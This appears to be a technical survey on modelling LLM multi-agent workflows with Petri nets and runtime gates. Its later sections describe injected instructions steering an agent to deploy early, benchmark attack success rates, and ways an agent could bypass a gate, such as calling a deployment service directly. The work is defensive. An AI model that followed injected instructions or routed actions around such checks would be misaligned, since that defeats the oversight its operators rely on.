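In Claude Code, the model can hand a task to a subagent, which works in its own context and returns only a summary. According to Anthropic's *Subagents*, the model decides when to delegate by comparing the task with a written description of each subagent. Subagents can start further subagents, down to a depth limit. LangGraph can start a separate copy of a step for each item in a list. Its official guide, LangChain's *Graph API*, recommends this mechanism, called Send, when the number of items is unknown before the run.

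A place/transition net does not record which helper belongs to which agent. If two agents each have a helper and both helpers put their tokens in *helper done*, either agent can collect either result. A net with fresh names prevents this. Its tokens carry names, and its transitions can create a name that no other token has and check whether two tokens have the same name. When an agent starts a helper, the helper and the waiting agent each get a token with the same new name, and *collect* requires the two names to match.

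*Decision Problems for Petri Nets with Names* (Rosa-Velardo and de Frutos-Escrig, 2010) proves that reachability is undecidable for these nets, so no algorithm gives the right answer for all of them. Coverability and boundedness remain decidable, but they are at least as hard as the Ackermann level described earlier. The proof uses names to test whether a place is empty. An extra place holds the current name, and only tokens with that name count. To run the test, the net replaces the current name with a fresh one. If the tested place was not empty, its old tokens stay there forever and cannot be used. A target marking without such leftovers is therefore reachable only if the place was empty at every test. The request numbers in *CAPMAS* make old copies of a credential useless in the same way.

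A designer can still check whether two newly created agents can hold the same lock, because that is a coverability question. Whether a run can end with no agents and no open tasks is a reachability question, which may have no general method. Similarly, an algorithm can decide whether the number of different names in the net has a limit, which for agents means whether the number of helpers can keep growing. No algorithm can decide in general whether the number of tokens with the same name has a limit, which means whether one helper's backlog can keep growing.

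Nets within nets go further by making each token a net, so an agent can carry its internal stages with it. Rosa-Velardo and de Frutos-Escrig report that reachability is undecidable even with two levels. If the inner nets can also pass nets to one another, the model is as powerful as a Turing machine. The program RENEW can simulate both kinds of net, but a simulation covers only the runs it executes.

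*Decidability and Undecidability Results for Recursive Petri Nets* (Haddad and Poitrenaud, 1999) studies a milder extension in which reachability stays decidable. A transition can start a new copy of the net with its own marking, and the parent continues when the copy ends. This resembles a subagent that returns only a summary. But the copies share no places, so they cannot compete for a lock. Claude Code's subagents start in the main conversation's working directory, where they can overwrite one another's files. The recursive net fits much better when the worktree isolation setting gives a subagent its own copy of the repository.

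### Waiting until nothing is left, and priorities

A place/transition net cannot test whether a place is empty, and two conditions in LangGraph require that test. When LangGraph has started one worker per item, the step that combines their results must wait for all of them, so it runs in the next superstep. The run ends when every step is inactive and no messages are in transit. Without the test, the combining step could fire in the net while some workers are still running.

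An inhibitor arc adds the missing test by enabling a transition only if a certain place is empty. Reachability remains decidable with one inhibitor arc, but Esparza and Nielsen note that it is undecidable for nets with at least two. This is because a machine with two counters can imitate any computer program if it can add one, subtract one and test for zero. A place can serve as a counter, and an inhibitor arc can test whether it is zero. Akshay, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017), in *On Petri Nets with Hierarchical Special Arcs*, point out that coverability, deadlock and termination also become undecidable. There may therefore be no general algorithm for checking these properties even in workflows with just two steps that each wait for an unknown number of workers.

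Priorities need the same test, because a low-priority task may start only if no urgent task is waiting. Suppose a runtime has three queues, *urgent*, *normal* and *background*. Starting a normal task requires *urgent* to be empty, and starting a background task requires both *urgent* and *normal* to be empty. Priority tests often follow a fixed order like this, in which a transition that tests one place also tests every place before it. Under this condition, all four questions are decidable however many inhibitor arcs the net has. One of Akshay and colleagues' motivating examples is a workshop in which no workstation may take a job while a more important one is waiting.

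A workflow with a fixed number of waiting steps can also be modelled without inhibitor arcs. The designer lets workers finish only before the combining step fires, so if it fires too early, the remaining workers stay in *running* forever. The designer then checks whether the net can reach a marking with the fault and an empty *running* place, which only runs that waited correctly can do. This check takes more computation because it is a reachability question instead of a coverability question, but the net remains an ordinary place/transition net.

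### Cancelling everything at once

Reset arcs, introduced earlier as a way to revoke every copy of a permission, remove all tokens from a place. With them, coverability and termination remain decidable, but reachability and deadlock do not. Dufourd, Finkel and Schnoebelen (1998), in *Reset nets between decidability and undecidability*, found to their surprise that boundedness is also undecidable. Dufourd, Jancar and Schnoebelen (1999), in *Boundedness of reset P/T nets*, showed that three reset arcs are enough to make boundedness undecidable, but that it is decidable when only two places can be reset. For workflow nets with resets, generalised soundness and the other variants of soundness are all undecidable, according to *Soundness of reset workflow nets*.

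| Extension | Coverability | Reachability | Boundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| One inhibitor arc, or several in a fixed order | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Two inhibitor arcs without such an order | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Reset arcs | decidable | undecidable, but decidable with one arc | undecidable with three arcs |
| Fresh names | decidable | undecidable | decidable |

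For the inhibitor and reset arcs in this table, deadlock is decidable in the same cases as reachability. Combining the two kinds of arc can make analysis harder than using either alone. Akshay and colleagues prove that two reset arcs and one inhibitor arc can make coverability undecidable, unless the reset arcs follow the same fixed order as the tests. In the example with three queues, a command that empties *background* while urgent tasks are waiting would break that order.

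Before adding a reset arc, a designer should check whether the runtime cancels everything in one step. In the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a client's cancellation may arrive after the server has finished the work, and the server may ignore it if the request cannot be cancelled. The protocol's *Tasks extension* lets the server decide, for each request, whether a tool call becomes a long-running task that the client has to poll. The redesigned extension has no method for listing tasks, so a client that wants to cancel all of them has to keep their handles and cancel them one by one. A reset arc would wrongly model this as a single step that always succeeds. An ordinary net is more accurate if it has one cancelling transition per task and a second outcome in which the task completes anyway.

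Reset arcs suit rollbacks and switches that disable many things together, such as invalidating a credential. In *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), later steps of a workflow run while a verifier is still checking an earlier result. If the verifier changes that result substantially, the runtime discards the steps that depended on it and runs them again. Running steps before verification finishes cut execution time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting for each check. In a net, the rollback empties every place that holds work based on the rejected result, but it must not empty places that record irreversible effects, such as *email sent*.

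### Messages in a fixed order

The earlier model of a short message queue gave each position its own places, so it only works if the queue has a maximum length. Without that limit, an agent with a single ordered queue can imitate a Turing machine. It uses the queue as a tape, repeatedly reading a symbol from the front and writing its replacement at the back. Daniel Brand and Pitro Zafiropulo proved in 1983 that questions about machines that communicate through unlimited queues are undecidable.

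Reachability becomes decidable if the queue may lose messages, as Parosh Abdulla and Bengt Jonsson showed in the 1990s. A designer can use this result even for a reliable queue, because allowing losses only adds possible runs. If the version with losses never reaches a forbidden state, neither does the reliable version.

The order of effects can also change without any queue between agents. Khan found that LangGraph's ToolNode, the component that runs a model's tool calls, can run them in a different order from the one the model listed. A plain net with a fork shows this fault because it allows the parallel calls in any order. The remedy is a sequencer that commits effects in the listed order, which the net can represent as a chain of places if the number of calls is limited.

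### Tool lists that change during a session

A server that follows the Model Context Protocol can add, change, disable or remove a tool while agents are using it. Each such change triggers a message that tells clients to fetch the list again (Model Context Protocol, *Notifications*). Since the revision of July 2026, clients receive these messages only if they ask for them (Model Context Protocol, 2026, change list). A server must also state how long a client may treat its tool list as fresh, but Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results* describes this time as an estimate. The server may change the list earlier, and a client that cannot reach the server may go on using the old one.

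If the designer knows the tool in advance, a plain net can represent this. One pair of places records whether the tool exists, and another records whether the agent's list contains it. An agent calls a removed tool when *tool removed* and *tool in list* both hold a token. Refreshing the list more often shortens the period in which this can happen, but a marking with both tokens stays coverable.

The opposite problem is an agent that never learns of a new tool. In *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, users discuss a client that did not act on these notifications during a session. One contributor describes servers that offer only a login tool at first and add the user's other tools after login. If the client ignores the notification, the user has to restart the session. A net in which the list can always refresh would not show this problem, so the designer should leave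 out the refreshing transition when testing whether a run with such a client can finish.

A tool that nobody knew about when drawing the net has no transition. Some nets rewrite themselves during a run, but their rewriting rules also have to exist beforehand. A designer can add an *unknown tool* transition that may have any effect the agent's credential permits, which is safe but will raise many alarms. Having the runtime reject tools outside an approved list is usually better. The same applies to new kinds of agent. Claude Code detects a new or edited subagent file within a few seconds and uses it for the next delegation, without a restart. An agent that can write to the directory holding these files can therefore add a participant missing from the net.

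### Routing, arguments and merged data

LangGraph lets a routing function read the shared state and choose the next step. As explained earlier, free choice covers this if the net includes every choice the function can make. The function can return several destinations at once, which then run in parallel. A router with five possible destinations has 31 non-empty combinations, so a net that lets it pick only one destination would miss 26 of them. A step can also choose its successor by returning a Command object. LangChain warns that any fixed connections from the same step still run, so the net has to put tokens on both routes.

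In some systems, a language model acts as a planner and writes the whole workflow after reading the user's request. Ro and colleagues used such a planner to produce more than 100 different graphs. Nobody can check a net for these workflows before the request arrives, but the runtime could build and check one after the planner finishes and before the first step starts. For workflows of a few steps, this would take little time compared with the model calls.

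Arguments are harder to model. A database tool may be harmless when it reads and disastrous when it deletes, yet the net represents both calls as the same transition. The current revision of the Model Context Protocol encourages a similarly coarse view. Each request over the web names its tool in a header, so a gateway can authorise the call without reading the body, which contains the arguments (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can also choose to copy selected arguments into headers. If one of these names the target database, for example, a gateway can enforce a rule about it, and a coloured net can use the same few values.

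A few values cannot capture the meaning of a whole database query, so someone has to write code that sorts queries into classes such as "reads" and "deletes". The guard of a coloured net can then test the class. Supabase, a database provider, intends to have its tools ask the user before running a query that would delete data. The protocol supports this by letting the server respond that it needs more input. The client then repeats the call with the user's reply. Analysis of the net can check that no deletion runs without this reply, but not whether the server detects every deletion. A guard that examines arbitrary text is itself a program, so analysing a net with unrestricted guards is as hard as analysing programs.

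Arguments can also identify whose data a call affects. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol. A server that has to remember something between calls now creates a handle, such as the cart number in the Agentic AI Foundation's example, and the model passes it back as an argument. A model that has seen two handles can pass the wrong one, and because handles are visible text, one agent can copy its handle to another. A plain token in *cart open* can't represent either case. A coloured net with two made-up carts is enough to reveal the mix-up, and the fault disappears only if the server checks at every call that the caller may use that cart.

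Merge rules involve both counting and meaning. Chen and colleagues found that missing merge rules are among the workflow bugs that cannot be seen from the graph's shape alone. Existing rules can also cause bugs. If a LangGraph reducer appends returned values to a list, returning an empty list does not clear it. Suppose a workflow stops when its error list has three entries, and the developer tries to clear the list between attempts by returning an empty one. The second attempt then starts with the first attempt's errors and may stop too early. This bug is easy to find with a net, because the list is a place that gains tokens. The Overwrite command, which does clear the list, corresponds to a reset arc.

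If the order of the entries matters, the net needs a separate place for every possible list. There are 15 possible lists with two kinds of entry and at most three positions, but 12,207,031 with five kinds and at most ten positions. If the reducer asks a language model to summarise the entries, no net can be used to check whether the summary is right.

### Retries, timeouts and rate limits

A plain net can show much of the danger of retries without modelling time. Under the Model Context Protocol's current rules, if a response stream breaks, the request is lost and the client has to send it again under a new identifier. The server should stop work on the lost request, but it may already have finished, so a deployment can happen twice. Similarly, when a LangGraph step is interrupted or retried, it runs again from the beginning, including any actions it took before it stopped. If a step deploys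 a release and then pauses to ask a human whether it works, it will deploy again when the human replies.

To model this, the designer splits the step at each effect and each possible interruption, and adds a transition that moves the token back to the start. If a marking with two tokens in *deployed* is coverable, the step is unsafe to repeat. LangChain recommends idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. In a net with one deployment, a place *not yet deployed* with one initial token models the key. With many deployments, each key needs its own colour.

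To model durations, the designer needs a time Petri net, in which every transition has an earliest and a latest firing time, counted from the moment it becomes enabled. Suppose a tool answers after 5 to 20 seconds and the client gives up after 30. In a plain net, both *return* and *time out* are enabled, so the call can end either way. In the time net, *return* always fires first, so the analysis no longer reports a false timeout. The Model Context Protocol lets a client restart its timer when the server reports progress. If the server does this every 20 seconds, a 30-second timer never runs out, however long the work takes, so the protocol also recommends an overall maximum.

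Being able to force an event by a deadline brings back the earlier difficulties. Suppose two transitions compete for the same control token. The first also needs a token from place *p* and must fire as soon as it is enabled. The second doesn't need *p* and must fire after exactly one second. If *p* holds a token, the first always wins, so the second fires only when *p* is empty. The net can therefore test whether *p* is empty, and with two such places reachability is undecidable. If the net is bounded, however, a program such as TINA can group the infinitely many clock readings into finitely many classes, although the resulting graph can be far larger than the one without time.

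Rate limits and expiring credentials usually need a separate clock for each token. With a limit of 60 requests per minute, each of the 60 tokens becomes available again one minute after its own use. TAPAAL suits this case because it can analyse nets whose tokens have ages.

Before building a time net, a designer can check the net without times. In a time net of this kind, timing can only remove runs, so a forbidden marking that is unreachable without times is also unreachable with them, whatever the real durations are. A time net is worth building when the untimed check finds a reachable forbidden marking that only a timeout or a rate limit could rule out, and when the runtime enforces that limit.

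### Probabilities

A stochastic Petri net gives each transition a rate, and an enabled transition fires after a random delay that depends on its rate. The net's markings become the states of a Markov chain, from which a program can calculate expected costs or the chance that a run fails. With the usual exponential delays, the reachable markings are exactly those of the plain net, so adding rates does not change the results of the earlier tests.

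The probabilities needed to forecast failures are hard to set because they vary with the model and its settings. In a live test by Khan, supervising agents retracted 0%, 15.5% or 44.5% of plans on the same workload, depending on the model family. Suppose a run gives up after five retracted plans in a row and each retraction is independent. At a retraction rate of 15.5%, about one run in 11,000 fails, compared with one in 57 at 44.5%. Replacing the model could therefore make the forecast wrong by a factor of nearly 200 without any change to the net's places and arcs. Ro and colleagues also found that failure rates shift with the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words.

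A Markov chain also requires the next event to depend only on the current marking, but a language model's next action depends on everything in its context, including failures that the net's tokens do not record. For these reasons, a stochastic net seems useful for comparing the likely costs of two designs over a range of rates, but much less useful for arguing that a harmful event is rare enough to accept.

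### Caps as a way back to a finite net

Most of these undecidability results concern systems that can grow without limit, which no real deployment does. If the designer caps the number of agents, open calls and data values, the counting problems become finite. Rosa-Velardo and de Frutos-Escrig note that a net which creates no new names expands into an equivalent place/transition net. With a cap, a test that a place is empty can be replaced by a test that all its free slots are present. Reset arcs can stay, because Comlan, Chatain and colleagues have extended unfoldings to 1-bounded nets that contain them.

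| Feature | Extension | Useful cap | What the cap leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents created during a run | Fresh names, nets within nets | Agents at one time | Faults that need more agents |
| Waiting for all workers, priorities | Inhibitor arcs | Workers and queued tasks | Faults that need a longer queue |
| Cancelling everything | Reset arcs | Open tasks | Effects that nobody can undo |
| Ordered messages | Queues | Length and kinds of message | What the messages say |
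| Changing tool lists | Rewriting rules | A list of approved tools | New behaviour under an old name |
| Routing by text | Coloured tokens | A list of destinations | Whether the route suits the text |
| Harmful arguments | Coloured tokens with guards | A few classes of argument | Arguments in the wrong class |
| Merge rules | Coloured tokens with functions | List length and values | Whether the merged text is right |
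| Timeouts and rate limits | Time nets | Tokens per place | Durations outside the assumed range |
| Probabilities | Stochastic nets | None needed for a finite net | Rates that change with the model |

Existing runtime limits do not always cap the number of agents. LangGraph stops a run after 10,007 supersteps by default, but a single superstep can contain any number of workers. Claude Code limits how many levels of subagents there are, but this alone does little to limit their total number. If every agent starts four subagents, three levels contain 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 subagents.

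Suppose instead that the runtime allows at most four sub-agents at once, and they share five database connections. Each sub-agent opens one connection for reading, later opens another for writing, and closes both when it finishes. In the net, each of the four sub-agent slots has the places *free*, *started*, *one connection* and *two connections*, and a shared place holds the unused connections. The net has 17 places, 16 transitions and 237 reachable markings. None of these markings is a deadlock, because even when all four sub-agents hold one connection each, a fifth is left, and whichever sub-agent takes it can finish.

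A sub-agent might also start helpers of its own before it opens a connection, still with no more than four sub-agents in total. It can then finish only after its helpers have finished. The net has to record who started whom, so each slot gets four more places, one for each possible parent (the lead agent or one of the other three slots). Each slot also gets a place with three tokens. Starting a helper takes one token and the helper's end returns it, so all three are present only when the agent has no helpers running. *Finish* requires all three tokens, which replaces the inhibitor arc.

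| Net | Places | Transitions | Reachable markings | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four slots, only the lead starts agents | 17 | 16 | 237 | 0 |
| Four slots, sub-agents start helpers too | 37 | 40 | 10,089 | 532 |

In one of the deadlocks, agent 1 holds two connections and waits for its helper, agent 2. Agents 2, 3 and 4 hold one connection each and wait for another. All five connections are in use, so no agent can continue. The designer can repair this by having an agent close its connections before it waits for its helpers. Merging the four agents into identical tokens would have hidden the problem, because the net would not have represented that agent 1 was waiting for agent 2.

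The result for four agents does not hold for five. With a fifth slot, even the simple version can deadlock, with five agents holding one connection each. The runtime must therefore enforce the cap, as well as the net. Raising the cap in the net is practical here, since the version with helpers grows to 236,208 markings, which is still a small search. A designer who has not yet chosen a cap can also use identical tokens and let *start* create any number of them. The coverability test then shows that *one connection* can hold five tokens, so four is the highest safe cap for the simple version.

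Reusing slots also makes the net less accurate, because when an agent finishes and another takes its slot, the net represents both as the same agent. If the runtime gives every agent a new identifier, a late message for the old agent cannot reach the new one, but in the net it can. This may cause a false alarm, or hide a deadlock if the new agent is waiting for a message and the net lets it accept the old one. The designer can avoid both problems by keeping a slot closed in the net until no messages for its previous agent are left, provided the runtime also delays new agents until then. If the runtime does not, the net needs more slots than the number of agents the runtime allows at one time.

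## Conditions under which a result about the net holds for the running system

The result of a test on a net holds for the running agents only if the marking correctly describes the deployment throughout the run. Gu and Zhu state four conditions for this and prove that, if all four hold, the running system is safe whenever the net is safe. They assume the agent runtime contains a gate that holds the marking and decides whether to admit each tool call an agent proposes. When the gate admits a call, it fires the matching transition.

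### The four conditions and the proof

A concrete state x of the running system includes all its data, files, credentials and messages. The state is safe if nobody has carried out an unauthorised action. There are far too many concrete states to list, so Gu and Zhu only assume a relation between states and markings, written here as "M describes x". The conditions are:

1. The initial marking M₀ describes the initial state x₀.
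2. Suppose M describes x, and the system takes a step to x′. If the step is an admitted action or an outside event, and the gate fires t for it, then the marking after t describes x′. If the step is internal, such as reasoning or drafting, M still describes x′.
3. If M describes x and M is not forbidden, then x is safe.
4. Every step is of a kind named in condition 2. So no consequential action and no outside event bypasses the gate.

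The proof shows by induction on k that after k steps, the gate's marking Mₖ describes the real state xₖ, and the net can reach Mₖ under its supervisor. Condition 1 covers the start. By condition 4, the next step is an admitted action, a recorded event or an internal step. For an admitted action or a recorded event, the gate fires a transition that the supervisor allows, so the new marking is reachable, and by condition 2 it describes the new state. An internal step leaves the marking unchanged, and the marking still describes the state. Under a safe supervisor, the net cannot reach a forbidden marking, so by condition 3 every xₖ is safe.

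Gu and Zhu show that none of the conditions is superfluous. For each, they give a system that violates only that one and becomes unsafe:

| What fails | Example | What secures the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | The net starts with an approval that no human gave | Care in writing the net |
| Condition 2 | The gate takes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes the staging database | The code that maps calls to transitions |
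| Condition 3 | The forbidden markings leave out those in which a credential has leaked | Care in writing the net |
| Condition 4, for actions | The agent calls the deployment service directly | Sandboxing and credential brokering |
| Condition 4, for events | An incident freezes releases, but the gate never records it and admits a release | Authenticated reports |

The code that maps calls to transitions is considered the part most prone to error. A tool whose behaviour changes during a run can also break condition 2, because the gate keeps firing the old transition for it.

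The theorem covers only safety. A system in which nothing ever happens trivially meets conditions 2 and 4, so the four conditions cannot guarantee that any work gets done. Results about forbidden markings carry over, as do upper limits such as "at most five requests in flight", provided the place accurately counts the requests. For freedom from deadlock, the designer also needs the reverse of condition 2, which requires that whenever the net enables a transition, the real system can take a matching step. If a lock service crashes, the net may still show a free lock and an enabled transition while every agent waits.

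### What the gate has to do

The gate admits a proposed call only if the call corresponds to a transition, a validator accepts its content, the current marking enables the transition, and the supervisor permits it. The theorem treats the validator as given. The gate will admit a malicious patch or a message that contains a secret if it passes all four checks.

The second condition has three practical requirements. The first is that the gate handles proposals and events one at a time, even when several agents propose at once. Suppose *approved* holds one token and agents A and B both propose a deployment. If the gate checks both proposals before it fires either transition, it finds the token both times and both deployments start. The gate must therefore check and fire in a single indivisible operation. This should add little delay, because a check is a table lookup while a model call takes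 seconds, and the calls can still run in parallel once the gate has admitted them.

The second condition is that no outside event occurs between a transition's firing and the moment the action it admits takes effect. If the gate fires *publish* and a freeze begins before the deployment service acts, the release goes live during the freeze, although the marking shows it as published beforehand. Long calls can meet this condition only if the net models their start and finish separately, so that the firing that admits a call represents only its start.

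Finally, the gate must not fire an event's transition before the event occurs. If it records the end of a test run early, the net marks the staging server as free while the tests are still using it.

Sandboxing confines what an agent's code can reach. In credential brokering, a trusted program holds the credentials that the tools need, and the agent never sees them. Together they can ensure that consequential actions go through the gate, but they do nothing to ensure that the gate learns of outside events. Here the source of the event matters:

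- The result of an admitted call comes back to the runtime that made the call, so the gate sees it.
- A human decision is also safe if it can only take effect through the gate's own authenticated interface.
- Any other event, such as an incident or the completion of a rollout, has to reach the gate in a report from its source over an authenticated channel.

The gate stops admitting actions when an event matches no enabled transition. This safeguard does not catch missing or late reports. An incident reported an hour late, for instance, still matches an enabled transition. Gu and Zhu therefore require the gate to have every such report before it admits the next action. For example, it could check the incident system for a freeze before admitting a release. A freeze could still begin between the check and the publication, so the safest arrangement is probably for the deployment service itself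 to block publication during a freeze.

The "consequential" steps in condition 4 can include more than calls that change data. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which studies agents that must follow a company's procedures, proves that an ideal verifier keeps a run valid exactly when it checks every point at which the run could first depart from the procedure. A verifier that checks only calls that change data misses an agent that gives a customer wrong instructions or skips gathering evidence, and a check on a later call cannot undo that. If such steps matter, they need their own transitions, and messages to users must also pass through the gate.

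Gu and Zhu simulated the gate on their release agent, with a script in place of the language model. In up to half of the cases the script followed an injected instruction to deploy immediately, and it sometimes proposed a legitimate action two steps early. Over 10,000 runs per setting, the gate let through no unauthorised deployment and every run finished, but the gate also refused about 1.5 legitimate proposals per run. With a classifier that blocks only malicious requests, about 15% of runs had an unauthorised deployment even without injected instructions, because a request can be premature without being malicious. The script always went through the gate and no incident occurred, so the simulation results assume the fourth condition.

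### ToolFence, a gate whose net grows

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) built a gate of this kind for real language models in *ToolFence*, using a coloured net. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, but no outside content. It writes a set of capabilities, each stating a permitted tool, the kind of effect it may have, where each sensitive argument must come from, and how often the agent may use it. A request to pay one 100-dollar bill becomes a token for a single payment of that amount to the bill's payee.

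The net has three kinds of place, which hold the stage of the task, the capabilities and the evidence. Tool results go into the evidence places. They can supply a value that a capability needs, such as an account number from a bill that the user named, but they cannot create a capability. A call goes ahead only if the stage, tool, effect and arguments all match and the capability has a use left.

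ToolFence also meets the requirement that calls be admitted one at a time. It makes the check and reserves a use in one indivisible step, which moves the use from "free" to "held". It then counts the use as consumed if it gets a receipt for a completed call, or frees it if it gets proof that the call never ran. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays held until someone establishes what happened. An agent whose payment request gets no answer therefore cannot pay twice, though its task may remain unfinished.

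Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants malicious instructions in the data they read. With the model Qwen3-max, the results were:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 66.3% |
| ToolFence | 0% | 64.3% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 61.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 43.1% |

AttriGuard replays proposed calls with the influence of outside content reduced, and CaMeL runs the agent's plan in a restricted interpreter. So a net is not the only way to reach zero on this benchmark, but here it reduced the number of completed tasks the least. On a subset of 200 cases, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

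The initial set of capabilities often leaves out a step that the task needs. When the agent proposes such a step, another isolated language model reviews it and may approve a grant. The gate then adds a new transition rule and a new capability token to the net. A check made before the run did not include this rule, so its result no longer holds. Suppose the initial net lets the agent read confidential files but gives it no way to send anything out, so the marking for a leak is not coverable. That marking may become coverable after a grant to send email, and the reviewer may miss this because it sees only one proposal at a time.

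The grants are nevertheless what makes the system useful. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B on another benchmark, ASB, Li and colleagues switched them off:

| Version | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% |
| ToolFence with grants | 44.3% | 5.1% |
| ToolFence without grants | 35.8% | 4.8% |

Without grants, the rules stay fixed during the run, so a designer could check them completely beforehand. In this test, removing grants would have lowered the share of tasks completed by 8.5 percentage points and barely improved security.

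If the reviewer can grant permissions during a run, the gate could test the enlarged net from its current marking before each grant takes effect. For small nets, this test takes far less time than the reviewer's model call. Alternatively, the designer could list every grant the reviewer may give and test the net with all of them present, as for permissions that vary from run to run. With or without these tests, the limit on each capability still holds when the net grows, because every use still draws from a counted stock.

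However, testing the net cannot correct a bad grant. ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks spread over long tasks, where 29.4% of attacks on Qwen3-max still succeeded, compared with 76.3% without a defence. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to overly broad grants. Such a grant resembles a failure of the theorem's condition 1, because the net holds an approval that the user never gave.

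### Replaying logs against the net

The other way to keep the net and the system consistent is to record what the agents do and compare the record with the net afterwards. This is called conformance checking and comes from process mining, the study of business processes through their logs. It doesn't stop agents from departing from the net, but it needs no change to the runtime and can show that the net is wrong.

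To detect actions that bypassed the gate, the designer needs to replay records from the services themselves, such as the deployment service's list of releases. The gate's own list of firings always fits the net, because the gate only fires enabled transitions. When agents run concurrently, though, replaying service records can report a fault that never happened. If the clocks of two machines differ slightly, one agent may appear to take a lock just before another releases it.

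The log also has to be complete. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for tool-using agents, specifies that a trace should record a permission decision for every attempted call, and a start and an end (completion or failure) for every call that ran. Denied and cancelled calls need a decision and a final "cancelled" entry, so that nobody mistakes them for calls that succeeded. The start and end entries match the separate start and finish transitions that the net needs anyway.

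In token-based replay, a program fires the transition for each log entry in turn. If a token is missing, the program inserts it, counts it and carries on. *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) gives the usual measure, fitness, which is 1 for a run that replays to the end without inserted tokens. The standard formula is

fitness = ½(1 − missing/consumed) + ½(1 − remaining/produced),

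where the initial token counts as produced and the final one as consumed. Take a net with three steps in a row, *request*, *approve* and *deploy*, and a log that contains only *request* and *deploy*. The run produces three tokens and consumes three. One is missing when *deploy* fires, and one remains where *approve* should have taken it. The fitness is ½(1 − 1/3) + ½(1 − 1/3) = 2/3. In a chain of 20 steps, the same missing approval gives a fitness of 0.95, which looks like a good result. For safety, a designer should therefore look at every inserted token and ignore the average.

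Alignment finds the lowest-penalty explanation for the differences between the log and the net. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) describes three kinds of move: the log and the net advance together, only the net advances, or only the log does. In the example, the lowest-penalty alignment has the net perform *approve* alone, which counts as one deviation. The designer can assign different penalties to different deviations. But no alignment can show whether the human never approved or the log lacks the entry.

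Finding an optimal alignment is PSPACE-complete for 1-bounded nets, like reachability, even if they are also sound workflow nets. It is NP-complete even for some nets without choices. Plain replay takes much less computation when each log entry names exactly one transition, because it then needs only one firing per entry. This is a good reason to include transition names in the log from the start.

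In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) apply these methods to language-model agents. They simulated a coffee shop with four agents, for orders, stock, preparation and refunds, and converted 371 runs into XES, a standard format for event logs. Comparing the logs with the specification showed that the ordering agent had left out the calculation of the total, and that the preparing agent had skipped its time estimate and then inserted a step to remake an item. Among similar orders, 13 runs included the estimate and 4 did not. Vu and colleagues provoked some of the failures, used the same model for all agents, and left concurrent agents for future work. The method clearly finds skipped and inserted steps, but there is no evidence yet of how well it finds conflicts between agents that act at the same time.

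A skipped step is not always a fault, because agents may reach the same goal in different ways. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) uses process mining to separate variation the developer specified from accidental variation. This distinction is simple to make with a net, provided the designer has drawn every acceptable variant.

A model derived from logs is a poor basis for testing what could go wrong. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts a compact finite-state machine, not a Petri net, from recorded runs in milliseconds and uses it to predict an agent's next step, predict failures and stop runs early. A deadlock test must also cover orders of events that have not happened yet. A net that allows only what the log contains will lack any deadlock that has not yet occurred. A net in which everything is always enabled has the opposite defect, since it would replay any log with a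 fitness of 1 and rule nothing out. Nets derived from logs may still help a designer notice a forgotten transition.

Replay and gating can also share one set of rules. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) use temporal logic instead of a net to write rules about the order of tool calls, then use those rules both to score finished runs and to check calls before they execute. Some rules work only for scoring finished runs. For example, "Every opened file must eventually be closed" cannot fail until the run is over, so a gate can never refuse a call for breaking it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that rules about single calls, earlier events and time limits can all be checked on a recorded trace, but rules about the meaning of free text cannot be checked this way.

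Elkoussy and Perez's experiments also give evidence about how agents react to a refusal, which Gu and Zhu had to assume. In one setting, the software blocked a call that broke a rule and issued a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. Compliance rose in five of seven models, and agents rarely repeated a blocked call unchanged. In a stricter setting, the software ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and four of the seven models did worst there because they had no chance to recover. The tasks were artificial and contained no attacks, and a hijacked agent may well be more persistent. For ordinary mistakes, though, a gate that refuses the call and lets the agent continue seems better than one that ends the run.

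## Petri nets compared with other ways of checking agent systems beforehand

Designers can look for many of the same faults with the main alternatives to Petri nets: the specification language TLA+, message sequence charts, solvers that analyse access policies, and the proof assistant Lean. Researchers and companies are now applying all four to language-model agents. Each covers something that a place/transition net leaves out, but misses or handles poorly some things that a net covers well.

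### TLA+ model checking

TLA+ describes a system by its variables and the steps that change them. A designer can write the system in PlusCal, which looks like ordinary code and translates automatically into TLA+. TLC, the program that Khan used, then searches the reachable states, much as a Petri net tool searches the markings. In PlusCal, the two agents that take the repository lock and the staging server in opposite orders look like this:

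```
--algorithm TwoAgents
variables repo = "free", staging = "free";

process A = "A"
begin
a1: while TRUE do
      await repo = "free";    repo := "A";
a2:   await staging = "free"; staging := "A";
a3:   repo := "free"; staging := "free";
    end while;
end process;

process B = "B"
begin
b1: while TRUE do
      await staging = "free"; staging := "B";
b2:   await repo = "free";    repo := "B";
b3:   repo := "free"; staging := "free";
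    end while;
end process;
end algorithm;
```

Each label starts one indivisible step, and `await` blocks the step until its condition is true. The six labels match the net's six transitions. The search finds the same six states and the same deadlock, after a1 and b1. Writing this program takes about as much effort as listing the net's arcs, but PlusCal is easier to extend with data. To record which version of a file an agent has read, the designer adds one variable, whereas a place/transition net needs a place for every version.

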